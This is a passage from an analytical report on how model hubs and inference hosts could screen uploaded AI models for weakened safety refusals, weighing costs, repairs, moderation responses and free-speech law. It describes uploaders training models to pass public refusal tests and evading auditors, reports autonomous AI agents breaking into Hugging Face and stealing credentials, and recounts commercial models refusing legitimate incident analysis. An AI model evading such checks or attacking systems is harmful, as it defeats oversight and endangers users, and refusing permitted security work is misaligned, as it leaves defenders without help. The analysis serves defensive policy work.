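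Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for particular files, including requests from automated programs. Automated traffic would mostly cause a few unnecessary tests. A more serious problem is that a download threshold does not protect the first people to download a model. Ali and Case found a model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, so a rule that waited for 200 would not yet have triggered a check.

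The hub must also count and test copies separately from their originals. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists 1.79 million downloads in 30 days for the official compressed version of a model called Ornith. A trigger that counted only downloads from the original's page would miss all of them.

To see how the stages fit together, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 weakened models advertise themselves and 100 do not. Suppose also that the scan catches 80% of weakened models with a 5% false-positive rate, and that the behaviour test catches 95% with a rate of 0.5%. These are assumptions, not measurements. If the groups do not overlap, a month looks like this:

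| Stage | Models checked | Time per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read names, tags and cards | 100,000 | Well under a second | Negligible |
| Activation scan | 99,100 | 25 seconds | 688 GPU-hours |
| Behaviour test | 8,430 | 150 seconds | 351 GPU-hours |
| Human review | 968 | 15 minutes | 242 staff hours |

The 8,430 models tested are the 900 that advertise, 5,030 that the scan flags, 1,500 popular ones and a random sample of 1,000. The test flags about 931 weakened models and 37 sound ones, so 96% of its flags are correct. Testing every upload would catch about 950 weakened models, but it would wrongly flag 495 sound ones and use four times as much computing.

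In this example, the scan seems to find too little for the computing time it uses. It takes up two-thirds of that time and finds only 80 weakened models that could not already be identified by name. It also sends 4,950 sound models on for testing. Without the scan, the hub would need only about 142 GPU-hours in total and would still find nearly all the weakened models whose names indicate the weakening.

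Whether to scan everything therefore depends on how many weakened models are not advertised as such, which a hub can estimate from the random sample. If 100 of the 99,100 remaining uploads are weakened, a sample of 1,000 should contain about one. If accidental losses are common and 5,000 are weakened, it should contain about 50. Reviewers would have to check the results, since the test alone would wrongly flag about five sound models in the sample. A hub could run this experiment in a day, using about 42 GPU-hours, before committing to a permanent system.

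The sample would also show which kinds of models the scan misses. If testers kept finding models like DarkIdol among the uploads that had passed, the hub would know its scan was catching far fewer than 80%.

### Uploaders who try to evade the check

These estimates assume that uploaders do not adapt to the check, but some will. Ali and Case describe a malware author who knows how the platform's scanners work and tests a file against them before publishing it. Their experiments suggest that such testing would help an attacker. They collected 29 published ways of disguising malicious files, and each of the four established scanners they tried missed at least one. Their own scanner, which runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer, caught all 29.

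Malware and lost refusals are different problems, but the experiment supports a similar approach to both. A check that looks for traces of one known method, such as standard abliteration, fails when someone uses a different one. Testing the model's behaviour is harder to evade, but Messenger warns that developers can train a model to refuse well-known test prompts while complying with new ones.

Keeping test questions secret makes screening harder to evade, but honest developers need to know what standard their models have to meet. A hub can meet both needs with two sets of questions on the same subjects. It publishes the first set, along with the judge and the scoring rules, so that developers can test their own models. It keeps the second set private, replaces it regularly, and publishes the retired questions.

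Comparing results on the public and private question sets can reveal whether a derivative was trained to pass the public test. If the base model complies with 5% of the public questions and 6% of the private ones, while the derivative complies with 6% of the public questions and 60% of the private ones, the derivative's maker has probably trained it on the public set. The hub also needs to run the base model on every new private set, or it could mistake harder questions for a loss of safety. It should limit how often an uploader can resubmit a model and see the score, because repeated results gradually reveal what the private questions cover.

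A model may lose its refusals on only some subjects, as the start-up Abliteration's models did. If ten of a test's 500 questions concern cyberattacks, a model that lost all ten of those refusals would regress by only 2 percentage points overall. The hub has to score each subject separately to detect such a loss.

Scoring each subject separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hub tests ten subjects with a 5% false-positive rate on each, and the errors are independent, about 40% of sound models will fail at least one. To keep the overall rate below 0.5%, the hub would need a threshold of 0.05% per subject. A derivative that gained no refusals on a subject would then have to lose at least 11 to be flagged. Ten questions about cyberattacks are therefore too few, but 50 would be enough to detect a large loss. If the result for a subject is suspicious but doesn't meet the threshold, the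 hub can ask another 50 new questions.

An uploader can also conceal which model a derivative came from. About three-quarters of repositories lack usable information about their base model, so a blank field alone is not suspicious. The hub can try to identify the base from the weights, and can check a model that claims to be an official release against the real one. If the hub cannot find a base, it can still measure the compliance rate and apply an absolute limit, or tell users that the model could not be compared with its base. Uploaders then gain little by hiding the base, because the model is still tested.

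It is harder to deal with uploaders who replace the files after the original version has passed. The hub can tie each result to the files' hashes and withdraw it as soon as the files change. Retesting every new version would add to the cost, since the repositories in Protect AI's malware scans averaged about 3.2 versions each. But many updates affect only the model card or other documentation, and the hub would need to repeat the behaviour test only when the weights or their accompanying instructions and settings had changed.

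A hub will also need to recheck old files as its tests improve, because a model that passed a weak test may fail a better one. The hub could rescan its most popular models whenever it adopts a new method, and leave the 85.6% of models with fewer than 200 downloads until people start using them.

Compressing a model might also change its behavior, either by accident or because its maker planned it. The hub can test popular compressed copies directly instead of relying on the original's result. It can also compress a suspicious upload itself and compare the two versions. Ordinary compression moved the separation scores in Messenger's trial by at most 4.4%, so a much larger shift would be a good reason to investigate.

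Hub screening cannot stop a user from downloading a model with its safety training intact and abliterating it at home, though an inference host can retest the copy it runs at any time.

### Which uploaders screening would catch

Screening should work best on developers who weaken a model's safety training by accident. They have no reason to hide the model's base or prepare it for the test, and an ordinary set of questions would reveal a large regression. The hub would find most of these cases among popular models, and perhaps many among the rest if the scan can detect accidental losses. That hasn't been tested, because Messenger's 14 models did not include a clear example of an accidental loss.

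Makers who advertise uncensored models would be easy to find, as would the accounts that compress and repost their work. The behaviour test would mainly show the hub and its users how much each model had changed. It could also show when a maker has exaggerated, for example by claiming that a model never refuses.

A careful attacker would usually evade screening. With standard harmful requests, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected 19.4% of disguised attacks, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. If 100,000 uploads included ten such models, a test with those error rates would flag about two of them and roughly 1,000 sound models. A hub that presented its check as protection against careful attackers would mislead its users, who might trust a model more because it had passed.

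Makers who now advertise their models with words like "uncensored" could also become harder to find. They use these words because they attract users and usually have no downside. If a hub removed every model with such a name, many makers would choose other names. The people who moved Civitai's celebrity models to Hugging Face did this when they called them "Test model". In the example above, that would move up to 900 models a month from the cheapest stage of screening to the scan, which misses more of them and raises thousands of false alarms.

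## What to do with a flagged model

Makers have less reason to disguise a weakened model if a flag does not automatically lead to removal. Hugging Face already has milder options than removal. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, its content policy lists asking the user to change the content, "unranking" it, adding an adult-content label and restricting interactions, as well as removing the content and suspending the account. The policy doesn't specify when the company will move from one step to the next.

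### Publishing the result and telling the author

The mildest response is to put the test result on the model's page, where Hugging Face already has a feature for evaluation results. An entry might show that the model complied with 15% of 500 harmful requests, compared with 5% for its base. It should also include the results by subject, the refusal rate on harmless requests, the test version and the hash of the files. A programmer choosing between two medical models could then see that only one complies with more harmful requests than its base does.

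Publishing a wrong screening result would damage an honest author's reputation. Even a correct result would not reach people who never open the model's page, such as someone who installs a compressed copy through Ollama. A high compliance rate is also good publicity for makers of uncensored models, and Audnai already advertised how rarely the abliterated GLM-5.3 refused. A hub can limit this publicity by showing each result only on the model's page, so that visitors cannot sort models by compliance.

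Authors should see the result before the public does. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so everyone can read the accusation as soon as the author can. A private message takes a little of the author's time and lets them point out mistakes, such as a wrong base model. It doesn't help if the author has abandoned the account, and the maker of an "uncensored" model already knows what it would say.

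### Offering a repair

A notice is more useful if it comes with a fix. Two methods published in 2026 restore refusals to a fine-tuned model without retraining it.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and attaches a small network to it. The network reads the model's activations as it processes a request and scores the request from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

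Training a side network for every upload would be slow. The researchers instead trained side networks for models fine-tuned on 18 datasets, then trained a generator network to produce a side network for a model from its average activations on 50 sample prompts. A hub would need one generator for each base model. It could then repair a new fine-tune by running the 50 prompts and generating the side network in a single step.

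The HyperSafe tests covered 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, none of which were used to train the generator. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers from under 5% to between 19% and 31%, depending on the base model and the test. With HyperSafe, the rate was below 1% for every model. Accuracy on the models' own tasks fell by less than a percentage point on average, but that of a Llama model trained to sort news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%.

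HyperSafe suits an inference host better than a hub. Its side network adds only 3–4% to the parameter count, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the network out, and the model will then comply with harmful requests as before.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, put the repair into the weights. Their method, SPECTRA, is roughly abliteration in reverse. It takes the refusal direction r from the base model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned model, replacing each edited weight matrix W with:

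W + αr(rᵀΠW)

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and Π is a filter that keeps the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. If α is 0.5 and the filtered output for a harmful request measures 4 along r, the edit adds 2 in the direction of refusal. If the filtered output for a harmless request measures only 0.1, the edit adds 0.05, and the model should answer much as before.

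Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five specialised models that anyone could download, so their results are relevant to hubs. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in its own field, and how often GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of text to the request, succeeded against it. The last column gives the change in refusals of harmless requests, in percentage points.

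| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after | GCG success, before → after | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |

The repair worked well on the Gemma models and much less well on the Llama law and finance models. It also lowered the Gemma finance model's accuracy on a yes/no reading test from 91% to 86%. The harmless requests were 1,000 everyday instructions, so they may not show whether a repaired medical model would start refusing legitimate questions about overdoses. The researchers had to choose the strength and the filter size separately for each model. A hub using SPECTRA would have to do the same and then test the result.

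Unlike a side network, a SPECTRA edit stays in the file when someone downloads it. But anyone can remove the refusals again, so repair helps only with accidental regressions, where the author wants the refusals back. The hub should offer the repaired version as a separate file and let the author decide whether to adopt it, because the author knows best what the model has to do and will be blamed if it performs badly.

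### Making a model harder to find or get

Unranking makes a model less prominent. The version of the policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) doesn't define the term, but Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) describes lowering a high-risk model's visibility in the trending tab and in feeds. This could shrink the audience for the uncensored models that now appear on the first page of the trending list, but it doesn't affect people who arrive through a forum link or a command copied from GitHub. Compressed copies of an unranked model may also take its place unless the hub unranks them too.

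The adult-content label, "Not For All Audiences", puts a warning in front of the model's page. A visitor can click through it or turn such warnings off, and a program that downloads the files directly bypasses it. Hugging Face created the label to spare people violent and sexual content they had not asked for, so a programmer learns little from it about lost refusals. A label such as "refuses less than its base model" would be clearer. Staff already publicly ask authors to add the existing label, as no-mad did on one model's page in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*.

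Gating requires users to log in and accept conditions before they can download a model's files. To download huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, for example, users must share their contact details and accept a list of warnings, including one that the model's safety filtering is "significantly reduced". But the same page gives a one-line command for getting the model from Ollama instead.

Even without that command, the gate would be weak, because the author controls it. By default, anyone who shares a username and email address gets access automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. An author can instead approve each request by hand and ask how the person plans to use the model, but the maker of an uncensored model has little reason to turn people away. Authors can also block anyone without notice, including a researcher who wants to test the model. To protect the public,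 the hub would have to control the gate itself. The gate would still burden legitimate users, who would have to identify themselves and perhaps wait for approval, and it would fail as soon as one of them posted an ungated copy.

The hub can also refuse to run the model in the browser or to connect users to outside hosts that run it. This most affects people without powerful computers. It matters little for a small model that runs on a laptop, but a great deal for the huge DeepSeek derivatives on the trending list. Users can still go to a host that accepts these models, such as Venice.

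Removing a flagged model stops all downloads from its page, but people can repost the file, as Civitai's users did. Removal can also break applications that fetch the model when they start. If the hub suspends the account, the user loses all their other models, and for an account like RichardErkhov's most of those are ordinary.

### What an inference host can do

An inference host has better options, because it can block individual harmful requests and keep the model available for others. OpenAI's system for GPT-5 sorts requests by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access. For suspicious requests about biology or chemistry, it can instead block one user of the customer's application.

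Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, filters both requests and answers by default and tells the customer which category triggered a block, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. Filters can interfere with legitimate work. In *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, a customer whose material included content for moderation reported that Microsoft had refused a request to loosen the filters.

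OpenAI and Microsoft also test customers' fine-tuned models before deploying them:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects tested | 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit acts | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm |
| Pass threshold | Fixed for each category; value not given | Fixed, and customers cannot change it; value not given |
| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks it and names the failed categories | Microsoft blocks it, names the failed categories and does not charge for the training |
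| Advice to the customer | Retrain, aiming at the failed categories | Review the training data and resubmit |

These details come from OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. Microsoft checks the training data first, then simulates conversations with the finished model. It runs the tests in a private workspace and keeps only the verdict. This could be a useful precedent for hosts whose customers have confidential models.

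Both companies use an absolute standard, so their tests do not directly measure safety regressions. A model's refusal rate could fall ten points and the model could still pass, and its developer would never hear about it. Microsoft's four subjects also do not include cyberattacks. Egler and colleagues showed with malicious test models that determined attackers can get through OpenAI's checks too.

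The tests also produce false alarms, and neither company's guidance describes an appeal against a failed test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis retrained it with the same data and settings that had passed before, and it failed. Someone replied on OpenAI's forum that the company had rolled out an update to prevent this in future. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file without explaining what was wrong. A forum post is a poor substitute for an appeal because it depends on someone at the company noticing it.

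OpenAI's testing of new fine-tunes is ending. The company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January. Microsoft, by contrast, announced that current customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in a post on its blog titled *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

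Neither company's test is designed for weights that a customer trained elsewhere. A host that accepts uploaded weights usually cannot check the training data, and it may have to identify the base model itself. Such hosts can be much less strict, as the AI Forensics audit of image and video demos on Hugging Face found. A host could do better by testing the weights when a customer first loads them, repeating the test when the files change, and filtering requests to any model that fails.

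### A medical model that lost refusals by accident

Suppose a small company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions and posts the result. The hub sends both models the same 500 harmful requests. The base complies with 25 and the derivative with 75, a regression of 10 percentage points. The derivative complies with 60 requests that the base refused and refuses 10 that the base complied with, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

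A reviewer first confirms the base model and reads the 70 pairs of answers that differ. Fifteen of the lost refusals are now reasonable answers to questions that a doctor might ask, such as how much paracetamol is toxic. Without those questions, the regression is about 7 points. The other lost refusals are spread over several subjects, and nothing on the page suggests that the company meant to remove them.

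The hub should privately send the company the figures, some examples and a copy of the model repaired with SPECTRA, and give it 30 days to respond before publishing anything. If the company adopts the repair, the hub retests the model on harmful requests, harmless requests and medical questions, and publishes the new result. If the company does nothing, the hub publishes the original result, corrected for the 15 reasonable answers.

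The hub should not unrank, gate or remove the model in either case. It still refuses 85% of the harmful requests, and hubs carry official releases that refuse far fewer. A host can keep running it with a filter. If most of the lost refusals concerned, say, biological weapons, the hub should instead stop running the model immediately and shorten the 30 days to a few days.

### A model advertised as having no refusals

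Suppose a hobbyist posts an abliterated Qwen2.5-7B, like the one in the legal comparison, and advertises that it never refuses. The hub's test confirms a large regression. A week's notice is enough because the safety loss was deliberate, so the hobbyist doesn't need time to repair it and has little to dispute.

The hub should publish the result, add a label saying that the model refuses less often, and remove both the model and its compressed copies from its rankings. It should also stop running the model without a filter. These steps mainly affect people who would otherwise find the model by chance or try it in a browser.

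The hub should leave the files up. Anyone can make the same model with Heretic, and removing this one would lead other makers to choose less informative names. A gate would add little for the same reasons. But if the page offered the model for breaking into computers, it would violate Hugging Face's existing ban, and the hub should remove the model for that reason, whatever its test score.

The case for a gate controlled by the hub is stronger when the base model is more capable. An abliterated GLM-5.3, for example, could help someone who lacks the skill to abliterate the model themselves. But the original's safeguards are also easy to get past, so the hub would have to consider gating both models. Gating only the derivative would leave a very similar danger available for download.

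### Notice, appeals and outside scrutiny

The hub should tell both authors which files it tested, which base model it compared them with, the results by subject, the rule it applied and what it intends to do. It can include examples from its public questions without revealing the private ones. Except in urgent cases, it should act only after the notice period.

Hugging Face accepts complaints about its moderation decisions by email and promises to review them, but ConductAtlas records no deadline for a decision. In the EU, a platform has to review its decision promptly, and a user can also take the dispute to an independent body, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Hugging Face has committed to taking part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. A hobbyist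 in Brazil or India cannot take a dispute to one of these bodies.

A hub could offer everyone a better internal appeal with modest extra work. *Content Moderation*, the policy of the forum software company Discourse, gives users six months to appeal and assigns the case to a different moderator from the one who made the decision. For a safety regression, a new reviewer should check the base model, read the disputed answers and repeat the test with fresh questions and a different AI judge. The author should also be able to argue that the base model refused too much and that the derivative is right to answer. In the earlier example of staged screening, the hub wrongly flagged about 37 models a month. Even if all their authors appealed and each case took two hours, the appeals would take about 74 hours a month.

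Outside researchers need access to check that the system works. Bouchaud and Semenzin left private and gated Spaces out of their audit, so a hub that gates more models without exempting researchers would be harder to audit. This exemption should not depend on the model's author. Researchers also need the retired test questions, the results for models that passed, and supervised access to removed models. Otherwise they could not tell whether the hub had removed the right ones.

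The hub should regularly publish how many models it flagged, what it did with them, how many authors appealed and how many won. Successful appeals alone can't be used to measure how often the screening is wrong, because many authors will not bother to appeal and none will complain that their model wrongly passed. To estimate both kinds of error, the hub should have people recheck random samples of flagged models and of models that passed, and publish those results too.

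## Free expression and the value of models that refuse less

Many people who make or use weakened models think a hub should not judge a model's refusals at all, even with accurate tests and fair appeals, and some of their reasons are good.

### Whose values refusals carry

Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, wrote the best-known defence of weakened models, *Uncensored Models*, in 2023. He observed that most open chat models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so they copied OpenAI's refusals too. In his view, they also picked up American popular culture and a progressive political bias. He wants every group, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, to have a model that suits it.

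He gives an example from the training data for a model called WizardLM. As part of a spy story, the user asks for help hiding the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

Hartford deleted refusals and answers he considered biased from WizardLM's training data, then repeated the training. A reader asked how he could recognise a biased answer without substituting his own bias. The question is fair, because choosing which answers to delete is also a value judgement.

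A regression test might miss the resulting model. Hartford started from Meta's Llama, which had only been pretrained, so the new model would show no regression from its base. It refuses less than the ordinary WizardLM, but it was not derived from that model, since both were fine-tuned from Llama.

Hartford also argues from ownership that a model on his computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and knife do. This is a good argument against a law that forbids people to run models with weakened safety training. The argument is weaker against a hub's rule, because the owner can still abliterate a model at home, and the hub can claim the same control over its own servers and rankings.

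The objection about values is easier to appreciate when the refusals reflect a government's politics. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. It released the retrained version, *R1 1776*, on 18 February 2025 after identifying about 300 censored topics, according to TestingCatalog. eWeek reports that when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan, while the retrained one gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation.

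Whether a regression test would flag R1 1776 depends on who writes the questions. A set about weapons and cyberattacks would not mention Taiwan's independence. But a 2024 standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires models to refuse at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions, including some about subverting state power. Suppose a Chinese hub put 500 such questions to the original model and R1 1776, and the original refused 450 while R1 1776 refused 50. The compliance rate would rise from 10% to 90%, a regression of 80 points, which is as large as many successful abliterations produce. A hub testing questions about bombs would calculate the regression in the same way.

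A hub can avoid most of this problem by testing models only on requests for help with serious crimes that nearly every country recognises, such as mass murder or making biological weapons. Even Hartford says it is "unarguably a good thing" for public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as those about bombs or methamphetamine, but he objects to applying the same refusals to everyone's private copy. He argues that being curious about how to build a bomb is different from building one, and that the knowledge is not illegal. His legal claim is broadly true in the United States, but in the UK it can be a crime to possess information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse.

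A narrow test could help R1 1776. Perplexity used more than 1,000 examples to check whether the model still evaded sensitive topics, and found that its mathematics and reasoning were intact. The model card reports no test on harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a user cannot tell from the card whether the political retraining also affected the model's answers about weapons. If a hub published results by subject, users could find out, and the results might show that those answers had not changed.

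Some value judgements would remain. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and a question about explosives may come from a novelist. A test that leaves out contested subjects such as hate speech would also miss a model that had lost only its refusals to write racist abuse. That is probably acceptable if it means people with very different politics could trust the test.

Hartford has a more practical reason for wanting models that don't refuse. He favours "composable alignment", in which people start with such a model and add the values they choose. A school could add strict limits, while a crime writer could add hardly any. A hub would obstruct this by removing the starting model, but not by publishing that model's test results. The school could have its finished version tested as well.

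### Lawful work that refusals obstruct

Refusals caused problems for Hugging Face itself in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by a system of autonomous AI agents. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

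The security team wanted AI models to analyse the log, which meant sending them real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name these models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. It ran the model on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

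The episode quickly became political. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic was adjusting how often its safeguards block legitimate work.

However, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, not a weakened derivative, and the model already refused very little. The episode is good evidence that refusals can do harm, but weak evidence that defenders need models with their refusals removed. It also supports a relative standard over an absolute one. A hub that looked only for regressions would have had no reason to flag GLM-5.2, while a hub with a strict limit on how readily models comply might have restricted the model that its own security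 team later needed.

Defenders may have more need of derivatives that refuse less as open models start to refuse more. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The copy that Anthropic abliterated scored 3%, 2% and 12%. So GLM-5.3 does refuse dangerous requests, at least when they are plainly worded, and a regression test on such requests would easily detect the loss of those refusals. If they blocked an investigator during an attack, the investigator could rephrase the request or go back to GLM-5.2, but might reasonably prefer the abliterated copy.

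The attacking agents in the incident were OpenAI's own models, which were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* notes that OpenAI had reduced their refusals of cyber tasks for the test. The incident is therefore not a simple case of safeguards helping attackers, although normal refusals might not have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

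Other people have lawful uses for weakened models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, on using them for cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, says police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Hartford cites a novelist whose villains commit rape and murder, and defends erotic role-play as lawful whether or not others approve.

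AI companies can meet some of these needs by giving approved professionals a less restricted model, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders. That works for a large bank's security team but does little for a novelist or a freelance tester whom no company has approved, and it doesn't help anyone who cannot send confidential evidence to an outside company. Those users would lose something if hubs removed weakened models, but very little if hubs only published test results, which a freelance tester might find useful when choosing between models.

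Safety researchers also publish flawed models on purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, a problem the researchers called emergent misalignment. They posted open-weight versions on Hugging Face for others to study. Their version of GPT-4o still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a model like this might pass a regression test despite giving malicious advice elsewhere.

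People who design screening methods also need weakened models. Messenger's scanner and the repair by Han and Takahashi would have been harder to test without public examples of abliterated and uncensored models. If hubs removed every such model, their own screening would be harder to improve.

An exemption for research would be easy to abuse, because anyone can write "for research only" on a model card. A hub could instead screen research models like any others and publish the results. Researchers who post a deliberately flawed model have already described the flaw, so they have little reason to object. They would need an exemption only if the hub gated or removed models based on the results, and the hub could then ask for a paper or an institution's name.

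### Code as speech in the United States

Screening uploads before publication resembles prior restraint, in which a government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint because the public cannot judge material that officials have withheld.

The closest cases date from the 1990s, when the US controlled exports of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The court then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges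 could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, so the decision has no binding force.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. The government allowed him to export them in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that a rule aimed at what the code does when run can survive if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict speech much more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this standard.

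Both decisions concerned code that people write and read. People can't read an argument in a model's weights, which are closer to compiled software, and the Bernstein majority expressly left open whether compiled software is protected. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida also declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

But some derivatives clearly express something. Perplexity chose which answers R1 1776 should learn, and named the model after the year of the Declaration of Independence. A law that required hubs to test refusals would also be hard to call unrelated to expression, because it would concern which subjects a model will discuss. A court might therefore apply a stricter standard than the one in Junger's case, especially if the law covered political or sexual subjects. A law limited to detailed instructions for biological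 weapons would have a much better chance of being upheld.

In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge that an article about how hydrogen bombs work was dangerous enough to bar the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing it. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order to remove a popular model might fail in the same way, since anyone with a copy could repost it.

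### A hub's own rule

None of this prevents Hugging Face from screening voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The company may also have a constitutional right to choose which models it hosts. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules. A state law requiring Hugging Face to host abliterated models could conflict with this principle.

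It is uncertain how far the principle extends to hubs. The majority addressed products such as Facebook's main feed, not every online service, and a hub that accepts nearly anything makes fewer editorial choices than a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a platform is still expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to an AI system. A hub whose staff wrote the test and reviewed the results would have a stronger claim than one that let an AI judge remove models automatically.

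In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Officials can try to persuade Hugging Face to remove weakened models voluntarily. But if they threatened to investigate the company unless it complied, an uploader could argue that the removal was the state's decision, not the company's.

An uploader may still feel censored when a private company delays a model, even if no court would call it censorship. The hub can answer much of this complaint by letting people publish immediately and testing their models afterwards. It could reserve checks before publication for derivatives of the few base models that are dangerous enough to justify the wait. The Bernstein decision suggests that a clear standard, a deadline and a prompt appeal would make these checks fairer. Hugging Face's right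 to remove models at its "sole discretion" offers uploaders less protection than a published test would.

### Proportionality in Europe

European courts test restrictions on speech against several requirements instead of applying a near-ban on prior restraint. Under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must also be suitable for achieving that aim, go no further than necessary, and not do harm out of proportion to its benefits. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraint in principle but examines it with particular care.

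Suppose an EU country required hubs to block every derivative with a regression of more than 10 points. The law could state the threshold clearly, and preventing crime is a legitimate aim. The law's suitability would be debatable, because a determined person can make an equivalent model at home. The law would probably fail on necessity, since a warning or a published result would often be enough and restrict less. The threshold would treat a medical model that had lost a few refusals the same as one made for building weapons.

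In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright rule that in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads automatically. The court relied heavily on the rule's safeguards, and said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression. A screen for lost refusals has a more basic problem, because most weakened models are lawful. A rule that blocked every weakened model would block lawful material even if the screen made no mistakes, and false alarms would also block models that had not been weakened.

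A narrower law could survive a free-expression challenge. If it covered only models that gave substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, the benefit might be great enough to justify the restriction. The government would still have to show that blocking a derivative achieved something when the base model, or a copy of the derivative on another hub, remained available.

The same questions can help judge a hub's own rules. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately and with regard for users' freedom of expression. Unlike American uploaders, European uploaders therefore have some legal protection against a private rule.

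### One company deciding for everyone

Hugging Face's refusal to host a model matters more than a bookshop's refusal to stock a title that customers can buy next door, because much of the software that developers use downloads models from Hugging Face by default. The company's planned sale to Nvidia, due to close in 2027, would give that influence to the leading maker of AI chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to strengthen Nvidia's control over the software and tools behind AI.

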